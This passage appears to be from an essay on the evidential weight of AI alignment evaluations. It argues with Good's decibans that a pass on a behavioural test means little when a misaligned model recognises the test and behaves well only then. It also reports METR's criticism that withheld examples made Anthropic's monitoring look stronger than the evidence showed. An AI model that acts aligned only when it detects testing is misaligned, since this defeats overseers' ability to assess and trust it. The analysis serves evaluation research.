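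Such a doubt can make passing a behavioural test weak evidence of alignment. Suppose a well-aligned model passes 99% of the time, and a misaligned model that often recognises the test passes 90% of the time. The well-aligned model is then only 1.1 times as likely to pass. On Good's scale, a pass provides about 0.4 decibans of evidence, less than the smallest weight of evidence he thought people could perceive. Repeating the test would add little if the misaligned model recognises it every time.

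METR's remaining criticism concerns examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The case resembles that of the testers who report only their longest run of successes. A side-claim that the published examples were representative would have given reviewers a specific claim to question. But a reader without the withheld examples could have checked every step of a perfectly deductive argument and still not learned that this claim was doubtful.
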